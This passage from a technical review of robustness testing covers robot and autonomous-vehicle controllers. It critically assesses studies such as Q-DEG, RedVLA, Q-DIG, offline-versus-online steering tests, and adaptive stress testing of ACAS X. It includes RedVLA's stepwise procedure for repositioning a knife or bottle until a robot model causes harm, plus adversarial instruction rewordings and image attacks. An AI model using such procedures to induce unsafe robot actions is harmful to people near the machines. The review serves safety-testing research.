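This excludes scenes that no robot could manage, such as one with the bowl out of reach. But it also discards scenes where this robot always fails and a better one would succeed, which are the ones a validator would most want to know about.

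### What Q-DEG found

Zhao and colleagues tested three models, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on ten pick-and-place tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. They compared Q-DEG with randomly sampling scenes close to the standard layout, and with CMA-ES rewarded for failure alone. Each method had 3,200 runs, enough to test 800 scenes.

All three methods found hundreds of scenes in which the robot failed in some but not all of the four runs. The failure-only search found about as many as Q-DEG for the two weaker models, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. For π0.5, the most robust model, Q-DEG found more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a varied collection gives the search more starting points for reaching unusual scenes.

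The experiments measured variety by using a separate image network, DINOv2, to compare the first camera images. This is a fairer test than counting filled cells, because Q-DEG is designed to fill them. But it only measures how different the scenes look, so we don't know how many distinct causes of failure the search found.

When Zhao and colleagues drew scenes evenly from the whole permitted range, the robots failed consistently in most of them. Only 179 of the 800 scenes for π0.5 produced both successes and failures, compared with 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. A tester who just wanted failures could have found them by choosing scenes at random. Q-DEG is useful for finding the limits of what a robot can do, but this experiment provides no evidence that it would find rare failures.

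### RedVLA: moving one dangerous object

Q-DEG counts a run as a failure when the robot does not complete its task. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for runs in which the robot causes damage or danger. It leaves the instruction unchanged and adds one object to the scene, such as a knife or a wine bottle.

The requirement can concern a single moment, a running total or a sequence of events. For example, a run counts as harmful if the robot hits a bottle, knocks a plate several times, or puts a fork in the microwave and then closes the door. Zhang and colleagues built 135 such scenes in ten categories. Human annotators used the path of the robot's gripper in ordinary runs to choose the added object's starting position, and checked that an existing model could cause the intended harm.

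The search then changes only the object's position on the table:

1. Run the robot and record the path of its gripper.
2. Stop if the intended harm occurs.
3. Otherwise, find the point on the path closest to the object. If the intended harm is picking the object up, use the nearest point where the gripper closed.
4. Move the object 1 cm towards that point, or less if the full step would make it overlap something, and repeat up to ten times.

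This needs no access to the model's weights or activations. Across the ten categories, it caused the intended harm in an average of 64.9% of attempts on OpenVLA, the weakest of six models, and 95.5% on π0.5. In ordinary runs without an added object, π0 caused harm 0.5% of the time.

The 95.5% is a rate per attempt, and each attempt can include several runs, stopping at the first harmful one. Zhang and colleagues also replayed the finished scenes to measure harm in single runs. π0.5 caused harm in 59.3% of them when the object was where the search against π0.5 had left it, and in 57.0% when it was where the annotators had first put it. For this model, the annotators' placement and the repeated runs seem to account for most of the result. Averaged over all pairs of targeted and tested models, including pairs of two different models, the search raised the rate of harm by about 10 percentage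 points.

RedVLA's variety also comes from people, who define in advance the one harm that each search looks for. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list of objects and violations limits what they can find. Q-DEG doesn't need a list of failures, but it would not detect a broken bottle unless someone added that to the requirement.

The researchers also tried two models on a physical Franka arm, putting a knife on the target object or cups in the arm's path. In ten trials per task, the arm picked up the knife or knocked over the cups more than 80% of the time. These hazards aren't confined to the simulator, but the researchers placed the objects themselves, so these trials did not test the search.

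### Failing at the task and doing harm

A robot can fail without harming anything, for example by closing its gripper beside the bowl, and it can do harm while completing its task. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the two coincided:

| Outcome, as a share of all RedVLA runs | OpenVLA | π0.5 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, task completed | 36.1% | 63.6% | 50.4% |
| Harm, task attempted but not completed | 25.3% | 29.5% | 34.6% |
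| Harm, no contact with any task object | 3.4% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| No harm | 35.1% | 4.6% | 12.4% |

Two thirds of π0.5's harmful runs completed the task, so a search that checked only for task failure would have recorded them as passes. Retraining on successful runs could make this problem worse, because Q-DEG's procedure could add a run to the training data as a good example even if the robot knocked over a bottle on its way to the bowl.

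The models that were better at their tasks also did more harm. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of the ordinary tasks and caused harm in 90.5% of RedVLA attempts, while the original OpenVLA completed 76.5% and caused harm in 64.9%. Some of the harms require several correct steps, such as turning on the stove and then putting something on it, and OpenVLA caused these in only 23% to 28% of attempts. A low rate of harm may therefore just mean that the robot lacks the skill to complete the harmful steps.

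Neither kind of result is a failure probability. Zhang and colleagues put knives where the gripper was likely to go, and did not estimate how often a kitchen would have one there. Their results are still easier to act on than many of the crosswalk collisions, because the robot's own movement causes the harm. The added object stays still until the robot touches it, whereas in those collisions the pedestrian walked into the car.

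### Does retraining remove the weakness?

A developer can retrain a robot on the failures that a search finds, but the robot might then learn to handle only those cases. Q-DEG retrains the model without new human demonstrations. For each scene where some runs succeed and others fail, it keeps the shortest successful run and trains the model to imitate it. Zhao and colleagues added 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting, and held back a fifth of the difficult scenes from each method for testing.

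The table gives success rates before and after retraining with Q-DEG.

| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| Held back from random sampling | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| Held back from failure-only search | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
| Held back from Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

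The held-back Q-DEG scenes come from the same search as the training scenes, so some probably closely resemble scenes the model trained on. Scenes from the other methods are a better test of whether the weakness is gone. OpenVLA-OFT improved greatly on all of them. But π0.5, which gained 44 percentage points on Q-DEG's scenes, gained only 3 on those from the failure-only search, so it still had much of that weakness.

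Training on varied scenes seems to help, but the advantage over simpler methods is sometimes small. Averaged over the four test sets, π0.5 succeeded in 80.9% of runs after training on Q-DEG's scenes and 79.1% after training on scenes from the failure-only search. Training on scenes drawn evenly from the whole range, with no search, gave 75.7%. The difference between the two searches was larger for OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 79.2% of runs with Q-DEG and 64.8% with the failure-only search.

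Retraining also made all three models worse at the standard tasks. Zhao and colleagues consider this drop minor, but π0.5's failure rate on those tasks rose from 1.6% to 4.4%. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on which scenes the robot will meet. If it meets only standard scenes and scenes like Q-DEG's, retraining reduces overall failures only when scenes like Q-DEG's make up more than 6% of the total for π0.5, 10% for OpenVLA-OFT, and 85% for π0-FAST.

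The most direct test would be to repeat the search on the retrained model and compare the number and kinds of failures it finds with those found before. Zhao and colleagues do not report such a test. Their results show that retraining can help in scenes other than those used for retraining, but not how many other weaknesses remain or whether retraining created new ones.

The researchers tested retrained models on a physical arm, using two bowl-grasping tasks with 20 trials of each. The original model and the models retrained on scenes from the other methods often moved to the same wrong places, while the model retrained with Q-DEG reached the right bowl more consistently. A trial counted as a success once the gripper was around the bowl's rim, so the result is more about finding the bowl than handling it.

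#### Retraining on different wordings

A team with some of the same members has tested retraining on instructions instead of scenes. In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to reword an instruction in eight styles, such as slang or overly formal vocabulary. Their search, Q-DIG, keeps one instruction per style and favours those that make the robot fail about half the time. For example, a robot that can "push coke can" may miss the can when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

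Retraining OpenVLA-OFT on eight Q-DIG wordings per task raised its success rate on two held-back wordings from 63.9% to 88.9%. On wordings from Embodied Red Teaming, an earlier search that rewards failure without aiming for particular styles, its success rate rose only from 66.2% to 66.9%. On simple rephrasings it fell from 90.3% to 84.7%. The model seems to have learned Q-DIG's styles much more than it learned to understand instructions in general.

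Results for other models were more favourable. GR00T N1.6's success rate rose by about 20 percentage points on all three kinds of altered wording, but fell from 77.0% to 64.8% on the original instructions. Training π0.5 on any of the three kinds raised its average success from 76.8% to between 82% and 83%, so the search had no advantage over asking a language model to rephrase the instruction. In a different simulator, simple rephrasings helped OpenVLA-OFT most, raising success on unfamiliar wordings from 37.0% to 60.5%, compared with 52.2% for Q-DIG.

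Srikanth and colleagues also tried two held-back wordings on a physical arm that had to push a can. Retraining raised success from 0 to 7 out of 10 trials with one wording, and from 8 to 9 with the other. The first improvement is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it comes from a single wording. They could run only 3 to 12 rounds of search because every candidate needs several runs, and they suggest using a learned predictor to reduce the number of runs.

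#### Stopping the robot instead

Zhang and colleagues left the robot model unchanged and trained a separate guard, which reads π0's activations during a run and stops the robot when the estimated risk is too high. The training data included safe runs with a dangerous object present, so that the guard would not simply learn to detect knives. The guard reduced the rate of harm from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks in its training data and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two tasks outside it, so its benefit partly carried over to new tasks. Ordinary success fell by 4 percentage points on the familiar tasks and 10 on the new ones.

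## Paired tests: do failures found cheaply occur in the real system?

A failure in a simulator or on a stored image may not happen in the real machine. To find out how many failures carry over, a tester can run the same conditions in a simpler test and a more realistic one and compare the outcomes. The pair might be stored images and a driving simulator, or a simulator and a physical car. Under each condition, the controller fails in both tests, in neither, only in the simpler one or only in the more realistic one.

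A failure that occurs only in the preliminary test wastes an engineer's time, but one that occurs only in the real system is more serious, because a tester who relied on the preliminary test would miss it. Testing the real system only under the conditions predicted to cause failures shows how many of those failures recur, but not how many others the preliminary test missed. Measuring both requires also testing the real system under conditions where the controller passed the preliminary test.

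### Errors on stored images and failures in driving

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, made this comparison for networks that steer a car from camera images. They extended it to three networks and 90 driving scenarios in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). The scenarios varied 32 features of the road, weather, vehicle and surroundings.

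In the offline test, the simulator's autopilot drove each scenario while the program recorded images and the autopilot's steering. The network predicted a steering angle for each image, and an average error of 2.5° or more counted as a failure. In the online test, the network steered the simulated car itself, and straying about 1 m or more from the middle of the lane counted as a violation.

| Steering network | Large image error and violation | Large image error only | Violation only | Neither |
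|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 36 | 1 | 40 | 13 |
| Chauffeur | 15 | 0 | 57 | 18 |
| Komanda | 23 | 1 | 53 | 13 |

Of the 76 tests with a large image error, 74 also ended in a violation. The other two came very close to the limit, and Ul Haq and colleagues think the car would have crossed it on a longer road. But only 74 of the 224 violations, about a third, occurred in tests with a large image error.

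Even the 74 out of 76 is less impressive than it looks, because violations occurred in 83% of all tests. The rate was 77% in tests with a small image error and 97% in those with a large one. On a safer network, where most scenarios end without a violation, the share of large image errors that lead to one could be much lower.

Tests on stored images missed these violations mainly because small steering errors add up as the car drives. In one scenario, the network was never more than 1° off on the stored images, but when it drove, the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the middle of the lane. A steering error bends the car's path, so the distance from the intended path grows roughly with the square of the distance travelled. If the front wheels of a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase stay 1° off, the car is 1.5 m to the side after about 21 m. On stored images, the same error stays at 1° on every frame.

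The stored images also show the road from where the autopilot drove. Once the car drifts under the network's control, its camera may show the lane from positions the autopilot was never in, so the image test cannot show whether the network can steer back.

The limit of 2.5° may have been too generous. Ul Haq and colleagues derived it from a car travelling at 30 km/h that moves 1 m sideways in 2.7 seconds. These figures fit a car travelling in a straight line 2.5° off course. If 2.5° is instead the angle of the front wheels, the car follows a curve and ends up about 4 m to the side, so the limit equivalent to 1 m would be about 0.6°. A stricter limit would catch more violations but also flag more safe runs. The choice of limit does not explain everything, though, because the rank correlation between image error and distance from the lane centre, which needs no limit, was below 0.5 for all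 three networks.

A closed-loop test could take 20 to 30 minutes, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which the image test would be enough. They used more than 700 scenarios to learn rules that predict when the two tests agree. The best rule for predicting agreement, which applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with a paved surround, was right 71% of the time. A rule for predicting disagreement was more accurate. Autumn's two results differed in about 95% of scenarios on curved roads, so a closed-loop test is needed there. The same rule did not hold for Chauffeur, whose two results agreed slightly more often than not on most curves.

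Both tests used simulated images, so the researchers also compared the networks' errors on simulated and real footage. They matched 92 simulated sequences to real ones with similar steering. The average errors differed by no more than 2.5° in about 96% of the pairs for Autumn and Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur. The 2.5° limit is loose because it is as large as the error that counts as a failure.

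### A replication that found close agreement

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They objected to averaging the error over a whole run, since a long stretch of good driving can hide a few bad seconds. They also objected to treating an autopilot's steering as correct when the autopilot had followed a different path.

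They tested their own versions of Autumn and Chauffeur in a simulator and on a small physical car. For each run in which the car left the track, they used only the 63 images from the last three seconds before it left. They matched each image to the most similar-looking one from human driving on the same part of the track and used the human's steering as the correct answer. The limit was again 2.5°.

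| Method and network | Failing runs caught, out of 18 | False alarms in 18 normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run, Autumn in simulation | 7 | 0 |
| Whole run, Chauffeur in simulation | 9 | 0 |
| Last three seconds, Autumn in simulation | 16 | 0 |
| Last three seconds, Chauffeur in simulation | 18 | 0 |
| Last three seconds, Autumn on the car | 16 | 4 |
| Last three seconds, Chauffeur on the car | 18 | 5 |

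The last row follows the study's column totals and text, although one cell in the study's results is 16. Stocco and colleagues missed about half the failures when they used whole-run averages, much as Ul Haq and colleagues had. When Stocco and colleagues looked only at the last three seconds, nearly all the failures had large image errors.

This shows that averaging hid much of the evidence, but it does not mean the image test can replace driving. A tester can pick out the last three seconds only after letting the network drive and seeing where the car left the track. The images also come from that drive, so they include views from positions the network had steered the car into. Ul Haq and colleagues were trying to predict failures from images recorded beforehand, which is harder and would save more work.

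The replication also made failures easy to distinguish from normal driving. All the failing runs used altered images, with added noise, blur or fog, for example. The normal runs came from a single lap per network on unaltered images. A method that detected only altered images would therefore have got a perfect score. A harder test would have included runs in which the network coped with the alterations.

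The false alarms on the physical car had harmless causes. In one, the human corrected the car's course after a bend, while the network kept going straight. In another, the network started to turn a few frames before the human did. Both ways of driving kept the car on the track, so steering differently from the human was not necessarily an error.

### From a simulator to a small physical car

Comparing a simulator with a physical machine comes closer to what a manufacturer wants to know. Zhao and colleagues' physical trials with a robot arm, however, measured whether retraining had helped, not whether simulated failures recurred. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested the same conditions in a simulator and on a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. They ran the car on an 11 m track and built copies of both the car and the track in the simulator.

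The researchers tested three steering networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, all of which completed 50 laps under normal conditions without leaving the track. They then altered the camera images during the drive in 19 ways, each at five strengths, which made 285 conditions across the three networks. For each condition, they ran one lap in the simulator and one with the physical car.

Each lap's score depended on whether the car left the track, how early it did so and whether it recovered. The simulated and physical cars scored the same in 165 conditions, the physical car scored worse in 76 and the simulated car scored worse in 44. Equal scores are a strict standard, and a tester may care more about whether a failure occurs at all. From the published counts, we estimate that about 180 of the roughly 200 conditions that caused a failure in simulation (about 90%) also caused one on the physical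 car. Of the 86 conditions that the simulated car passed, the physical car failed 25 (29%).

The simulator was therefore much more informative than the stored images in Ul Haq and colleagues' study, where tests with a small image error still ended in a violation 77% of the time. But a tester who had stopped after simulation would have missed 25 failures. The agreement also varied with the type of alteration:

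| Alteration | Conditions | Failures in simulation | Failures on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| All | 285 | 197 | 206 |

The totals are close, but the simulator greatly underestimated how often changes in brightness, contrast and colour would make the car fail. Stocco and colleagues think real images contain noise and changes in light that the simulator leaves out, and that delays between the network's command and the car's response make real driving harder. During normal laps, the networks' steering angles had almost the same distribution in the simulator and in the real car, but the cars' paths differed. Comparing only the steering angles would have made the simulator seem more faithful than it was.

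Some of the disagreement may have other causes. The researchers trained each network twice, once on simulated laps and once on physical ones, so the simulated car and the real one did not run exactly the same controller. With a single lap per condition, chance could also change the outcome. The fog and snow were digital effects added to the camera images, so the physical laps tested a real camera, motor and track, but not real weather.

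#### Adversarial changes carried over less well

The researchers also attacked the networks by adding a fixed pattern to every image to push the steering to one side. An attacker with access to the network computes this pattern in advance. The simulated car failed in 32 of the 36 attack conditions and the physical car in 22. No attack did more damage on the physical car than in the simulator, so 69% of the simulated failures also occurred on the physical car, compared with about 90% for ordinary alterations.

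Nearly all of the difference came from Chauffeur, which failed in eight conditions in simulation and in none on the car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the variety and noise of real images weaken the attack. This is plausible because the effect of an attack pattern depends on its exact direction much more than the effect of random noise does. They advise testers to run such attacks only in simulation, because a network that survives there will probably survive on the car. Three networks and one type of attack are limited evidence for that rule, and a failure in simulation still needs a physical test.

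#### Choosing which passes to check

Testing all 86 simulated passes on the car would take a long time, so the researchers tried to pick out the doubtful ones. They ran each image through the network many times with random parts of it switched off, and measured how much the steering angle varied. A large variation suggests that the network is unsure. They selected the runs in which this uncertainty was above the median for all simulated runs.

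This selected 42 of the 86 conditions, and the car failed in 21 of them. It skipped the other 44, and the car failed in four of those. A tester would therefore have found 21 of the 25 hidden failures with about half the physical tests, while testing a random half would have found about 12. Stocco and colleagues put the time saved at nearly 13 hours, but 44 tests at their stated average of five minutes take less than four hours.

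### Correcting a simulator with a few target tests

The uncertainty check uses the physical results only to judge the method afterwards. A search could instead use each physical result to choose the next test. Parashar, Luo and colleagues do this in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (August 2026). They call the system that is easy to test the proxy and the one that is hard to test the target, and want to find as many different target failures as possible in a fixed number of target tests.

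Their method trains a model on the target tests run so far, which predicts how dangerous a new scenario would be. To judge a scenario x, it takes n scenarios near x and gets both the model's prediction r̂ and the proxy's result s for each. It also gets proxy results for k other nearby scenarios. The corrected estimate is

μ(x) = (1/n) Σ (r̂ᵢ − βsᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βsⱼ,

where the first sum covers the n scenarios and the second the other k. The number β sets how much to trust the proxy:

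β = [k/(n + k)] · Cov(r̂, s)/Var(s).

In an invented example, a score of 0.70 or more counts as a failure. The model predicts an average of 0.60 for four scenarios near x. The simulator gives those four an average of 0.40, but gives 12 other nearby scenarios an average of 0.60. The four were apparently milder than their surroundings. If Cov(r̂, s)/Var(s) is 1, then β is 12/16 = 0.75, and

μ(x) = 0.60 − 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.75.

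The search now treats x as a likely failure. If the simulator's results were unrelated to the predictions, β would be zero and the estimate would stay at 0.60.

The correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − [k/(n + k)]ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the proxy results and the predictions. The variance falls by at most about 2% when the correlation is 0.15, and by at most 25% when it is 0.5. The correction reduces only the scatter that comes from using a few nearby scenarios. If the model has learned something false about the target, that error remains, as Parashar and colleagues acknowledge.

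#### Rewarding new regions

To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly, the search also scores how much a scenario would extend the region already tested. It sorts the earlier tests into groups of similar scenarios. Let Z be the group that a new scenario belongs to, with "new" as one of the options, and let R be whether testing it would reveal a new region. The score is the mutual information

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R),

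where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is high when it is unclear whether the scenario belongs to a known group and learning R would settle the matter.

Parashar and colleagues say this favours scenarios far from earlier tests, but their formulas favour those just outside the tested region. The score cannot exceed H(Z), which shrinks once a scenario is so remote that it is almost certainly new. With a single group, the limit is 0.96 bits at one standard spread from the group's centre and 0.09 bits at three. Favouring closer scenarios may be useful in practice, since very remote ones are often unrealistic.

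Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Choose the candidate scenarios with the highest I(Z; R).
2. Keep those whose corrected estimate μ(x) reaches the failure threshold.
3. Divide them into as many groups as there are tests in the round, and test the scenario nearest the centre of each group on the target.
4. Retrain the model on all the target results.

#### Results on four tasks

Only the four-legged robot was a physical target:

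| Task | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Driving (nuPlan) | Open-loop playback of recorded drives | Closed-loop simulation |
| Picking up a can (SIMPLER) | Simulated robot arm | The same arm in a simulator with more visual noise |
| Walking at a commanded speed | Simulated four-legged robot | Physical Unitree Go2 robot |
| Detecting vehicles (KITTI) | Synthetic copies of street scenes | Real street images |

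Parashar and colleagues report that their search found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods. The gain was smaller on the driving task, where 32% of the search's tests were failures, compared with 23% for random sampling and 27% for the best competing method. The search therefore found 1.4 times as many failures as random sampling, and would have found 4.3 times as many if every test had failed.

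That gain over random sampling must come from the learned model and the rules for spreading out the tests, not from the proxy. When the researchers set β to zero, so that the search ignored the playback results, the share of failures rose slightly, to 35%. The failures were a little less varied, but the difference was within the variation between repeated runs. The correlation on this task was only about 0.15 in the dangerous regions, so the formula gave the proxy very little weight anyway.

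On the street images, where the correlation was about 0.5, using the proxy raised the share of tests that were failures from 17% to 24%. Replacing the proxy results with extra predictions from the search's own model lowered the share to 14%, so the gain did not come simply from having more numbers to average. Parashar and colleagues suggest that the synthetic scenes contain information missing from the scenario description.

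On the same task, more variety came with fewer failures. Without the reward for new regions and the grouping step, the share of failures rose to 32%, but the measure of variety fell from 0.78 to 0.48. Choosing scenarios only for novelty raised variety to 0.91 and cut the share of failures to 11%.

A few paired tests cannot show in advance whether a proxy is worth using. If 20 pairs show a correlation of 0.15, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.55. The search can still start with such a proxy, because β shrinks if the proxy's results turn out to be unrelated to the real system's. Building a simulator to serve as the proxy would be riskier.

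For the can-grasping task, the search found scenes, mostly with clutter around the can, in which the arm succeeded in the proxy but failed in the target. A tester who reran only the proxy's failures in the target would not have tried these scenes. Each proxy run took about 83 seconds, so the researchers could do only 110. For the four-legged robot, each run took about two seconds, so they could do 2,000.

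#### The physical robot

The robot had to follow commands for its forward, sideways and turning speeds inside a square of cardboard boxes. An average speed error above 0.7 counted as a failure. The researchers ran two rounds, each with 10 random tests followed by 20 that the search chose.

Failures made up about 60% of the new search's tests, compared with 50% for BAMS, a competing method that also combines tests needing few resources with tests needing many. Both figures varied by about 10 percentage points between the two repetitions, so this is weak evidence that one method is better. The clearest difference was in the most severe failures (errors of at least 1.0), which made up about 20% of the new search's tests and none of BAMS's.

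The failures are less worrying than they look from the numbers. At high commanded speeds, the robot reached the boxes, and its built-in obstacle avoidance stopped it. Stopping broke the stated requirement because the robot no longer moved at the commanded speed, but most owners would want it to stop. In a larger arena, the robot might have passed many of these tests.

The two systems also had different controllers. A policy trained by reinforcement learning controlled the simulated robot, while the physical robot used the manufacturer's walking mode. The experiment shows that a search can run on real hardware with only 30 tests. It does not measure how often a controller's failures in simulation recur when the same controller runs the physical robot.

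### Predicting failures from normal runs

A simulator is not always available. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) reports that, for robots that act on colour camera images, setting up an accurate one in a new environment can take months of work. Instead, it proposes running the robot only in normal conditions and predicting from those runs how it would perform in altered ones.

The prediction relies on an anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when an input looks too different from normal ones. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold, which lets the tester limit how often normal inputs trigger an alarm (the false-positive rate).

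That limit does not determine how many alarms correspond to robot failures. A robot may cope with an unfamiliar image, as the small car did on many of its altered laps. It may also fail through a series of small errors on images that each look ordinary, as the steering networks did. To measure how often either happens, a tester has to run the robot in the altered conditions, including some that raised no alarm.

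## Case reports and surveys: how aircraft, ship and road-vehicle testers use these methods

In most of the experiments above, researchers tested systems they had built or trained themselves. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) instead tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. They belonged to the team that validated the system and reported their findings to its designers. In 2020, another group applied the same method to flight-management software. These reports show that the search works on real aviation software, but they don't show that it works on neural networks, because neither system was a deep-learning controller.

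### Near-collisions between airliners

ACAS X monitors nearby aircraft. When a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away, it instructs the pilot to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed. The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program whose internal state could not be observed. Lee and colleagues simulated encounters in which every aircraft carried ACAS X. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

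When the simulated pilots had no instruction from ACAS X to follow, the search varied their turns, climbs, descents and changes of speed. A statistical model fitted to US radar data gave the likelihood of each pilot command. The pilots always obeyed ACAS X, with a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones. After an instruction, the search could change only their turns and speed. The sensors had no noise.

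Adaptive stress testing found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. Lee and colleagues started from situations that were likely to become dangerous, so the 18% is not a collision rate. They also say they cannot tell whether the other 82 encounters were safe or the search missed a near-collision. A case report like this can show that a method runs on a real system and finds failures that its designers want to know about, but not how many failures remain.

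Many of the near-collisions involved the pilot's delay in responding. In one, ACAS X instructed the higher aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X later reversed the instruction, again too late because of the delay, and the near-collision came 36 seconds into the encounter.

Other failures occurred only when a pilot flew very unusually, such as by first manoeuvring against the instruction or by suddenly diving towards an aircraft that was about to pass. The simulator left out the earlier warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so such dives are probably even rarer than the model assumed. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier in these cases, but it would then have raised more unnecessary alerts.

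The most useful result came from 100 encounters between three aircraft, 25 of which produced a near-collision. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, agreeing which one will climb and which will descend. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it stays level and they fly around it. The search found cases in which all three received conflicting messages, so all three flew at the same vertical rate and kept converging. One such case had nearly six billion times the probability density of another three-aircraft failure that took almost exactly as long. The search found this fault without being given any hint of it, but the designers already knew about it and were working on it.

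### Failures that one system has and another lacks

ACAS X was due to replace an older system, TCAS, so its designers also wanted to know where it might do worse. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side, one with each system, and searched for scenarios in which only one system failed. They call this differential adaptive stress testing. An alternative is to collect failures of the new system and replay them on the old one, but that takes a very large number of runs when both systems rarely fail.

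At the end of a run, the search receives

(E if the new system fails, otherwise −d₁) − (E if the old system fails, otherwise −d₂),

where E is a fixed bonus and d₁ and d₂ are the closest distances between the aircraft in the two simulators. It therefore scores well by bringing the aircraft together under the new system and keeping them apart under the old one. As in the ordinary method, it also receives the log-likelihood of the pilots' commands at each step, here added up over both simulators.

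The simulators use the same random-number seeds, so the pilots fly identically until the two systems issue different instructions. After that, the same seed can produce different commands, so a difference in outcome may be partly due to the pilots.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each:

| System that should fail | Runs with a near-collision, out of 27,000 | Starting encounters they came from |
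|---|---|---|
| ACAS X but not TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS but not ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Counting starting encounters is better than counting runs, because one encounter can contribute up to ten similar runs. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a gap as large as 22 to 10 would arise about 5% of the time. Ordinary simulations of 100,000 to 75 million encounters provide better evidence that ACAS X is safer, since it had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS in them.

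The differential search helps explain where each system is weaker. ACAS X alerts later, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. In one ACAS X failure, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS resolved the same encounter by alerting both pilots earlier. However, TCAS sometimes reversed its own instructions. In one case, each response came after the aircraft had crossed in altitude, so they crossed three times before the near-collision.

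### Faulty turns in a flight plan

For *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) worked with GE Aviation engineers to test the trajectory predictor of a commercial flight management system that was still in development. The predictor receives the airports, waypoints and winds, and calculates the path for the aircraft to follow. It processes the whole flight plan at once, so this was not a closed-loop test.

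The length of a turn's arc should equal its angle multiplied by its radius, and a difference of more than 10 feet counted as a failure. The search placed 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and chose the wind at each, so each flight plan consisted of 48 numbers. An expert set the typical distances and directions between waypoints, and the distribution of winds came from weather records.

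| How the flight plans were chosen | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Existing routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |
| At random | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

The guided search found 879 times as many failures as random testing, but it was only about twice as fast at finding the first one. Both first failures probably involved some luck. Random testing found one failure per 1,000 runs, so the first should take about 1,000 runs, and the guided search behaved much like random testing until around run 500. After that, it mostly produced variations on failures it had already found. Moss and colleagues note that some differ only slightly, so the 4,394 failures may come from very few faults in the software.

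Many of the failures occurred when two consecutive waypoints were identical, which is possible in the simulator but unlikely. Only the guided search found failures with waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one, the waypoints were 486 feet apart and the calculated turn continued about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. This failure is more useful to find than more cases with identical waypoints, because a developer who fixed only those cases would have missed it.

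The existing development tests worked through routes in the navigation database. None of the 5,000 sampled routes produced a discrepancy above a sixtieth of the limit, which suggests that those tests were unlikely to reveal this fault. Final certification uses separate, requirements-based testing under the aviation software standard DO-178C. Moss and colleagues present the search as a supplement to that testing, for finding problems during development. They gave the failures to the engineers but do not report what the engineers changed. Determining whether a faulty turn would endanger a flight would require simulating the complete flight-management system and the aircraft.

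### Ships built from black-box modules

Sitorus and colleagues tested a ship's collision-avoidance system in co-simulation, in which separate programs for the engine, rudder, autopilot and other parts exchange inputs and outputs. Suppliers can provide these programs without revealing how they work, so a tester can simulate a whole ship from different companies' parts but can observe only some of its internal behaviour.

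The collision-avoidance system was a simple set of rules. It ranked the other ships by risk, then halved the throttle and turned to starboard to avoid the most dangerous one. It could respond to only one ship at a time, a weakness Sitorus and colleagues knew about before they began. They looked for collisions by controlling two other ships. The search could give each ship up to five new waypoints, with turns of at most 30° and no turning back, and it lost reward for abrupt course changes. These limits keep the routes plausible, but they don't come from records of real traffic, so the results don't show how likely the collisions are.

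Because the modules hide part of the ship's state, the adversary was a recurrent network with memory of earlier observations. After training on 100 traffic situations, it caused collisions in an average of 66.8 of them across five training runs. The same learning method without memory averaged 65.2. Sitorus and colleagues conclude that memory helps, but the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. They don't report what happens when the other ships choose waypoints at random, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. Each training run took about five days on 64 processor cores.

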